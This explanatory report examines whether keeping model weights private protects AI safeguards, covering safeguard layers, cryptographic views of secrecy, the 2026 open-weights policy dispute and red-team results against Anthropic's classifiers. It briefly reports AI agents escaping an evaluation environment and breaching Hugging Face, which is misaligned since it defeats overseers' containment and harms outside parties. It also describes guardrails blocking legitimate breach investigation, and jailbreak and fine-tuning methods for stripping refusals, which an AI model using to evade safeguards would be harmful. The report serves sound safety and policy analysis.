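# Whether withholding model weights protects AI safeguards

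## What is withheld, and what secrecy can protect

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, answers the way its developer wants. Anyone who has the file containing the weights, and enough computing power, can run the model and also change it.

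*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) counts Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 as open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 are closed-weight models. The developer and the companies that host the model for it keep the weights, and everyone else can only send requests to the model.

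Companies that keep their model weights private say this helps protect the safeguards that stop a model from assisting serious harm, such as work on a biological weapon. Critics call this security through obscurity, meaning that it relies on attackers not knowing how a system works, and add that people get past the safeguards of closed models anyway. Whether the criticism is fair depends on what a company keeps secret and how much of the protection comes from secrecy.

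### How a closed model is served, and what surrounds it

A person who types a question into ChatGPT or Claude sends it to a data centre. Software there puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of the question and feeds both to the model, which computes an answer a fragment at a time. Businesses send requests from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). In both cases the weights stay on the server. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that a user can only send inputs and see outputs. A user with white-box access can read the weights and the model's internal states (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and compute with them.

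A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Developers use several at once so that one failure does less damage, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Anthropic names four layers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes much the same layers.

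Safety training, or refusal training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights. It is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals.

Safety classifiers are separate automated checks that run on the developer's servers, read requests, answers or internal states, and block what looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier is triggered in Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the internal states of GPT-5.6 and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a milder response, in which instructions added to the system prompt steer the answer away from harm.

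For monitoring, OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. In biology it adds human reviewers, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists the consequences: suspension of the account, possibly an investigation and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. Finally, access controls determine who may use which capabilities. Monitoring and access controls are also arrangements on the developer's side and are not contained in the weights.

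A safeguard can depend on both the weights and something outside them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model declines a broader range of dual-use requests, meaning those with both harmless and harmful applications, from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The ability to do this is in the weights, but the flag comes from outside, and somebody running a private copy would have no reason to set it.

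The significance of an attack depends on which layer of safeguards it got past. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful requests. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's system card come from tests on the GPT-5.6 models alone, without the classifiers that surround them in production. A poor score would suggest weak refusal training, but it would not show that a ChatGPT user could get the same result.

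*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs. Training a model to refuse requests needs none, because the result is stored in the weights. The same is true of leaving dangerous material out of the training data or "unlearning" it afterwards. Filters and access rules need a great deal of control, so they fail once the weights are public. A developer can release a filter with an open model but, as Zingg and colleagues point out, cannot make anyone run it. An open-weight model therefore has only the safeguards built into its weights, and their value depends on tamper resistance, meaning how much modification of the weights they survive.

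### The grades between closed and open

Release is a matter of degree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Irene Solaiman's scale, which runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open. Each step towards openness gives up some control.

API access covers several different arrangements. Some services return only text. Others also return some of the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token, or fragment of text. A user who sees these probabilities learns more about the model than the text reveals, but far less than the weights would reveal. A developer may also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples, the developer runs the training, and the altered model stays on the developer's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as letting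 users make authorised modifications at arm's length while preventing unauthorised ones.

Under vetted access, what a user can do with a model depends on who they are rather than on the interface. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI likewise reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders.

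Zingg and colleagues separate open weights from open data (the developer publishes the training data) and an open pipeline (the developer publishes the code and documentation needed to understand how the model was built). Most models that people call open have only open weights. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with closed weights and either open data or an open pipeline. So companies that withhold weights tend to withhold most other things too, though nothing technical requires them to. This is one reason people conflate arguments about the different kinds of secrecy.

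The table compares the two main forms of release, drawing on Shevlane, Dombrowski and colleagues, and Zingg and colleagues. The attacker is someone who wants harmful help from the model, and the defender is its developer.

| | Closed-weight release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can see | Answers, refusals, sometimes token probabilities | The weights and all internal states, plus any filter shipped with them |
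| Attacker can change | The prompt; the model itself only through a fine-tuning service, within its limits | The weights, the internal states during a run, and everything around the model |
| Attacker can undo | A refusal, for as long as a jailbreak keeps working | Refusal training, for good, on a private copy |
| Defender can see | Requests, answers, internal states, patterns across accounts | Only what users choose to publish |
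| Defender can change | Classifiers, instructions, account rules, the model on offer | The next release, which nobody has to install |
| Defender can undo | Access, for one account or for everyone, but not answers already given | Nothing that someone has already downloaded |

An information advantage is what one side knows or can observe and the other cannot. Under closed release, the developer holds most of this advantage, and it works against honest customers too. Zingg and colleagues note that a customer of a closed service cannot be certain of receiving the model the developer advertised. The bottom row shows the starkest difference. Even *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models that argues against treating openness as an either-or choice, treats it as a basic fact that released weights cannot be recalled.

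### Four separate secrets

"Secrecy" in this debate can mean withholding the weights, the design of the safeguards, the exact rules they enforce, or known jailbreaks. A company can withhold any of these and publish the others.

The weights are the most closely held. OpenAI added stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies to its internal handling of Astra.

Both companies publish an outline of how their safeguards are designed, including what kinds of classifier they use, what the classifiers take as input and what happens when one fires, but they withhold the details. Sometimes users also aren't told when a safeguard is applied. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, identifies an example in Fable 5's system card, which describes limits on help with AI development.

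Anthropic is fairly open about its exact rules, at least for cybersecurity. Its list for Fable 5 gives examples of prohibited uses (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work (such as debugging). But the published rules don't show where a classifier actually starts blocking requests, which users find out by trying. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it can widen or narrow that margin.

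Known jailbreaks are a different sort of secret, because the developer wants to learn them and keep them from everyone else. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks has four components, one of which is discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Anthropic therefore explicitly counts an attacker's ignorance as protection. That protection can fail, since a second person may find the same technique independently.

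### Why cryptographers distrust obscurity

The objection to relying on secrecy in this way is older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published a survey of military cryptography with six rules for a good cipher. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), requires a cipher that does not depend on staying hidden and that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key is a short piece of information, today usually a random number, that selects one of a great many ways to scramble messages.

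Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) built the same assumption into the mathematics. It defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations. The key *i* selects one, *T*ᵢ, which turns the message *M* into the cryptogram *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*. The enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. "The enemy knows the system" has since become a slogan known as Shannon's maxim.

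Shannon anticipated the complaint that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He first answered that the unknown part of the design can be counted as part of the key. If an interceptor cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use, that adds one choice among three. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, already has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so hiding the type adds very little compared with the secrecy even a weak cipher gets from its key. He also answered that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because designers must expect an enemy to find the system out eventually.

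Later writers gave more practical reasons for keeping the key secret rather than the design. Schneier (2004) wrote in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that "cryptographic algorithms make terrible secrets" because a secret, once lost, can't be regained, and a design is harder to replace than a key. He also claimed that public scrutiny is what improves security, but that is more about repairing flaws than about secrecy. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons to prefer secret keys. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. And if a key is random, its owner can calculate how much work it takes to guess, whereas nobody can say how hard it is to guess a design.

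The principle still allows secrets. Petitcolas stresses on his site that designers must treat the method as public while creating it, which does not oblige them to publish it. CITP reads the principle as advice about which secrets to rely on, and discusses law professor Peter Swire's suggestion that secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system, and more when probing is hard or impossible. The four secrets differ rather sharply on this test. Anyone with an account can probe a public chatbot's rules by asking questions, and can learn a little more from each refusal. Secrecy is much more useful for the weights, because users can get answers without getting the file.

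### Are the weights a key?

Model weights differ from a cryptographic key in ways that weaken one possible reply to the critics, that the weights are the key and so the one thing even Kerckhoffs would let a company hide. A key is tiny, and each pair of correspondents can have their own, while the weights are one enormous file, identical on every server that runs the model, so a single leak gives away the whole. Changing a key takes moments and makes the stolen one useless for later messages, but changing the weights requires expensive training or retraining and doesn't stop the stolen copy from working. A key also guards something else of value, whereas the weights are themselves what the thief wants, so they seem more like the message in Shannon's scheme.

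The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for the dispute. Someone without the key to a good cipher gets nothing, but someone without the weights can still ask the model for help and may get it by using a jailbreak. The safeguard then fails even though the weights are still secret. Critics who point to jailbroken closed models are right to the extent that keeping the weights secret doesn't protect a chatbot as well as keeping the key secret protects a cipher.

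Safeguards on the server come closer to the cryptographer's ideal of a part that is easy to replace, though some are easier to replace than others. Written instructions are the quickest to change. OpenAI puts its rules on when GPT-5.6 must ask a user for confirmation into the system message, partly so that it can update them rapidly. A classifier takes longer. To revise Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind it, consulted experts inside and outside the company, made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests, which took "several weeks" in all. That revision was meant to reduce false alarms (biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests), and an urgent repair might go faster. But the one comparable case also took more than a few days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable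 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the US government lifted its restrictions on the two models 19 days after imposing them, and that both came back with added limits.

That is slower than replacing a cryptographic key but much faster than developing a new frontier model. Unlike new weights introduced after a theft, a new classifier also takes effect for every user at once, because their requests have no other route to the model.

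### Control over use

Shevlane's account of structured access, his term for controlled interaction with a model through an interface, explains this last property, which does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without seeing the file. A developer can therefore let people use the tool while keeping the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, and to laboratories that print DNA to order. These laboratories screen orders for dangerous sequences, and customers who know about the screening still have to go through it.

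Shevlane argues that releasing the information selectively does not achieve the same thing, because no amount of "how to" knowledge lets a user do only good things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could either get no text at all or find substitute code online and get everything. A developer who lends the tool has finer control and can refuse some requests while answering others, watch how people use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

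Reading the complete rulebook and the full design of the classifiers may well help an attacker compose an attack. But the attacker's requests still pass through the classifiers, the account still builds up a record, and the developer can still close the account.

The events of June 2026 show the strongest form of this control. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until July 1. If the weights had been public, the same order could have stopped only new downloads from Anthropic.

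Withholding weights thus combines two kinds of protection, secrecy and control over use, which the word "closed" tends to blur together. The cryptographers' objection applies to secrecy, and most strongly to hidden rules and unpublished jailbreaks, which anyone may rediscover by trying. It doesn't apply to control over use, because that control would work the same way against an attacker who knew everything about it.

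The developer can control how the model is used only while the weights stay on its servers. Someone who stole them could run the model without sending requests through a classifier or keeping an account that could be suspended. For that reason, Shevlane counts strong cyber defences against theft among the controls that structured access needs. Petitcolas's general lesson from Kerckhoffs, that every secret is a potential source of breakage, applies to the weights too.

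## The main positions and who holds them

Most public statements in this dispute date from the summer of 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, news reports said US officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and 22 other companies and organisations responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. More signed later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about the effect such models would have.

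Three positions emerge from these statements, though hardly anyone holds one of them whole.

### Closed weights as a real barrier

Those who defend withholding reason roughly as follows:

1. Some models can now give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
2. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use the model, block requests, ban accounts, repair a safeguard that has failed and, as a last resort, withdraw the model.
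3. An attacker outside those servers works half blind, seeing answers and refusals but not what produced them, and leaves a record with every attempt.
4. A developer who publishes the weights gives all this up and cannot get it back.
5. So withholding the weights of a dangerous model prevents some harm that publishing them would allow.

The conclusion requires only that closed models be harder to misuse than open ones. A jailbreak of a closed model therefore doesn't refute it, unless jailbreaks are so easy and lasting that the difference disappears. OpenAI concedes, about its own safeguards against hacking, that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

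Amodei replied to the letter on Anthropic's website, where he states the second and fourth premises directly. He writes that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He thinks it makes no difference to this risk whether a model comes from China. His larger worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. That worry has little to do with published weights, since the most dangerous such model may be one that a state trains in secret.

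Amodei's most specific argument concerns biology. He fears that capable models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US government's accelerated COVID-19 vaccine programme. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time helps the attackers more.

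But Amodei does not want a ban, and said he had "never advocated" one, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Forbidding American businesses to use open models would miss the people he is worried about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and writes that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". So he accepts the premises of the first position but recommends a policy that belongs to the third.

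Two government bodies support parts of the argument. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks, and added that people who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it does on such tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes much the same powers to closed developers as the second premise does, and notes that developers permanently lose these powers when they release the weights. It also names benefits of openness.

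Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who criticizes how companies ration their models, gives the best description of the third premise. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that logging deterred attackers even when blocking failed. An attacker could keep opening fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping, but the provider logged everything. If the attacker was discovered later, defenders could see their methods, goals and targets. Saxe calls this risk "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and thinks it limited attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 let them work in private.

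Brockman makes the more limited claim that withholding buys time. In *The Defender's Window*, a post from August 2026, he explains that OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier that year, to give them an advantage over attackers. Other companies have since released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities are only a few months behind. He expected the next such model to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of the post is advice to other companies on how to secure their systems quickly. Brockman treats the spread of these capabilities as something to prepare for and doesn't call for anyone to stop it.

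Anthropic describes its own restrictions in similar terms. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that the company expected the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview to spread to others. It therefore released the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. On this argument, withholding can succeed even if an equivalent open model appears within half a year, provided defenders use the delay well. The argument fits software, because repairs made during the delay still protect people afterwards. It fits biology less well if Amodei is right about how long a defence takes.

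### Withholding as weak protection at a high price

Critics of withholding start from different premises:

1. People already get past the safeguards of closed models, so an attacker who cannot download the weights may get the help anyway.
2. Open models reach similar abilities within months, so whatever protection there was soon runs out.
3. In the meantime, restriction keeps the abilities from defenders, who follow the rules, and keeps outside researchers from finding and fixing flaws.
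4. It also concentrates power over the technology in the few companies that hold the weights.
5. So withholding weights protects little and costs more than it protects.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the benefit is small, and premises 3 and 4 imply that the drawbacks are large. Several of the people usually counted on this side accept only one of these pairs.

Nvidia and its co-signatories draw on every premise except the second. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that putting advanced AI behind a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers, whereas open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They say open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".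 They also argue that organisations facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks.

Amodei disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter's signatories are somewhat more cautious than his summary suggests, at least about safeguards. They say only that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Both sides accept that release reduces the developer's control, but they disagree about whether outsiders' help makes up for it.

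People on different sides mostly accept the second premise. Brockman himself puts the gap at a few months. According to an article in Lawfare, open models are improving quickly and already speed up expert users' offensive work, but attackers cannot simply ask one to run a fully automated campaign. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity plan that malicious groups do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm, since capable mid-tier systems already help them. That weakens the case for withholding only the best models. Anthropic also used the premise when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Next Web reports Anthropic's objection that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model offered through a monitored service, so its availability doesn't show that an attacker could have had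 the same capability unobserved.

Critics of the third premise have a recent case to cite. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main online repository for open models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Hugging Face said it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, cites this as evidence against the view that open models are the danger and closed models the defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a broader case to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2023, arguing that open AI prevents black-box systems and lets universities, civil society and policymakers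 counterbalance large companies.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a safeguard can stop the wrong person, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a developer can also fix the problem by deciding in advance whom to trust. Brockman recommends this approach in his post, telling companies to get their security teams approved for OpenAI's less restricted models before they need them. Its success depends on how many defenders apply in time and pass the vetting, and a small team with no security staff is the least likely to do so.

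Z.ai argues that tools for cyber defence should reach open-source developers and small teams as well as the selected partners of closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. When announcing GLM-5.3, it wrote that an "open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and "must also have an open shield". It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. But Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It acknowledged that after release it could not control how people modified or used the model. This caution is hard to reconcile with the view that withholding weights achieves nothing.

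Saxe accepts the third premise more fully than anyone else here, but he regards open weights as the emergency. He finds it absurd to keep defenders from using Mythos, which runs on private servers where teams watch for misuse around the clock, while attackers can run GLM-5.2 unobserved. He thinks defenders have fixed the flaws that AI finds faster than attackers have exploited them. He wants the best models to reach corporate security teams and their vendors, even if attackers sometimes get access to closed models as a result. He objects to narrow access to a closed model, and a company could do everything he asks without publishing its weights. The word "withholding" covers both restricting access to a model and keeping its weights private, and arguments against one are often treated as arguments against the other.

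The fourth premise doesn't depend on whether safeguards work. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity, grants that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) he objects to letting "a handful of private companies" control access to frontier work. Someone could accept either argument and still believe that closed weights stop a fair number of attacks.

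Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known supporter of the letter, but he holds only part of this position. He has argued for having open models and has not argued that closed ones fail to protect anything. He shared the letter in his first post on X, which The State of AI quotes, and wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity but that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Fortune (2026) reports that he called the latest Chinese models "excellent" and said people should use them.

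### Judging each release by capability

On the third view, whether developers should publish weights has no general answer. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, develops this view most fully. Its first premise is that open-weight models have little in common besides their form of release. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but *Beyond the Binary* concludes that a single rule for all of them makes no sense. Most of them could not help much with a weapon, so withholding their weights would protect nobody. Amodei agrees about harmless models, calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

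Another premise is that wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can reverse only the decision to withhold. It therefore seems sensible to start with restricted access and widen it as evidence of safety comes in. *Beyond the Binary* recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its developer and others can effectively reduce the risks. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), another digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that many experts favour this kind of staged release.

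The answer may also depend on what a developer withholds. A company could publish its safeguard design for outside criticism while keeping the weights private, or offer a hacking capability only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. These arrangements address some of the critics' complaints about closed models without an irreversible release of the weights.

OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss model weights in August 2025 is an example of case-by-case judgement. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker with the weights would. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other open and closed models. This is a more relevant test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, because anyone with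 the weights can remove the refusals. The comparison also addresses how much a release adds to what people could already get elsewhere, which is the question behind the critics' second premise.

*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges a weakness in staged release, however: one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. One developer's caution then delays a capability only until a less careful developer catches up. Amodei says that testing would therefore have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

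The camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Nvidia and its co-signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would make open release the default until someone shows harm. *Beyond the Binary* puts the burden on the developer who wants to release, and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report draws on more than 100 experts, lists Seger among its writers and makes no specific policy recommendations, so none of the three camps can cite it as an endorsement.

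### What the holders stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and a free model of nearly the same quality takes customers from them. Critics have accused Anthropic of trying to protect that business, which Amodei denies. Anthropic's own staff also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a competitor's product. In his advice to defenders, Brockman names OpenAI's coding agent and its programme for vetted users, though he adds that there are plenty of competitors to consider.

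The letter's signatories have equally clear interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original 25 sells access to a closed frontier model (Microsoft is a partial exception, because its cloud business resells OpenAI's). Nvidia sells chips, which every organisation that runs its own copy of a model needs. Hugging Face's business grows with the number of open models. Perplexity, Konwinski's company, also signed and could build on open models without paying a rival for access.

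Z.ai gives its weights away but sells subscriptions and paid access to the models on its own servers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep earning money this way after releasing its weights. Z.ai also has reason to impress its shareholders. KrASIA reports that by late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing in Hong Kong, as GLM-5.2 drew attention.

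Saxe publishes a newsletter with paid subscriptions. Seger's institute and the Centre for Future Generations work on policy and do not sell models, although tiered release would create more work for evaluators and policy experts. CAISI and AISI are government bodies with a similar stake in testing.

Commercial interest explains company positions less than one might expect. Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models, yet both signed the letter within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI signed this defence of open weights in July, and in August its president warned that the next open-weight model would probably make attacks worse. A company can consistently oppose legal restrictions on open models and still expect some of them to do harm, so its signature is little evidence of what it thinks withholding weights achieves.

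### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about how much concentration of power people should accept in return for a given amount of safety, a question of values that no experiment can settle. The positions also differ on five questions that evidence can at least narrow.

1. **How far do attackers get without the weights?** The critics' first premise needs jailbreaks of closed models to be cheap, to last, and to yield help that is good enough for serious harm. If a useful jailbreak takes experts months and the developer soon closes it, the barrier is real even though people keep getting through.

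2. **What do attackers gain when weights are public?** Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that failed against Claude, but the size of the gain also depends on what the unlocked model can do and what attackers could already get elsewhere. The third position expects the answer to differ between a small chatbot and a model that can build working cyberattacks.

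3. **Does hiding the design of a safeguard help?** The comparison with open-source software suggests that publication would strengthen safeguards. Defenders of closed weights can accept this without giving up their main argument, because a developer could publish the design and keep control over use.

4. **Who can find and repair a failed safeguard?** The letter's signatories count on a large community of outside researchers. Those on the other side point out that only the developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once, or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

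5. **How long does withholding keep a capability out of reach?** A delay of a few months is worth a lot if defenders use it and attackers do damage once it ends. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts the second condition in the case of GLM-5.3, because, as Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release.

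## How far attackers get without the weights

People do get past the safeguards of closed models, as critics of withholding say. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had attacked, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

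But experts who attack models for a living needed ten minutes to jailbreak one of those systems and more than seven hours to jailbreak another. The number of would-be attackers a closed model stops depends on how much work a jailbreak takes and what the developer can see while someone is looking for one.

### The record of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually long public record of attempts to break them. The original version has two safety classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block.

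*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why the work focused on universal jailbreaks more than single lapses. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a person without training cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak seriously helps that person only if it works reliably, covers nearly every question they need to ask, and produces correct detail rather than general knowledge.

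For their first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the group's hours. Their mean estimate was 4,720, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the effort is usually summarised as "over 3,000 hours".

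No participant in Sharma and colleagues' test got all ten questions answered at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody got past six. One report looked like a full success, but they traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the system, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked correctly, but an attacker could still benefit from the fault in the software around it.

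The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of the previous answer and reworking the approach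 for some questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

The 3,700 hours quoted as the effort needed for one universal jailbreak are the combined hours of all participants, about eleven each, and most of them failed. The winning team finished within a week, so its own effort was a small part of the total. The team's hours are more relevant to a skilled attacker deciding whether to try. A developer estimating how many of its users could succeed would learn more from the 335 participants who did not clear the last question.

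The demonstration differed from real use in two ways that helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also banned nobody and left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target. But participants had only a week, and the top prize of $20,000 was small next to what a state or a well-funded group could spend.

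### A classifier that reads internal states

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version, which works in two stages. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, checks every exchange using the model's internal states. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier and combines the two results. Because the probe only passes exchanges on and does not refuse them itself, the system can tolerate a fair number of false alarms at the first stage.

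The second-stage classifier reads the question and the answer together. The older pair of classifiers judged them separately, so they missed some attacks in which each half looked harmless on its own. In tests with human attackers, Anthropic found that reading both together cut successful attempts by more than half but increased computation by 50%. The first stage is a probe that reuses numbers the model already computes, which brings the added computation for the whole system down to about 1%. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

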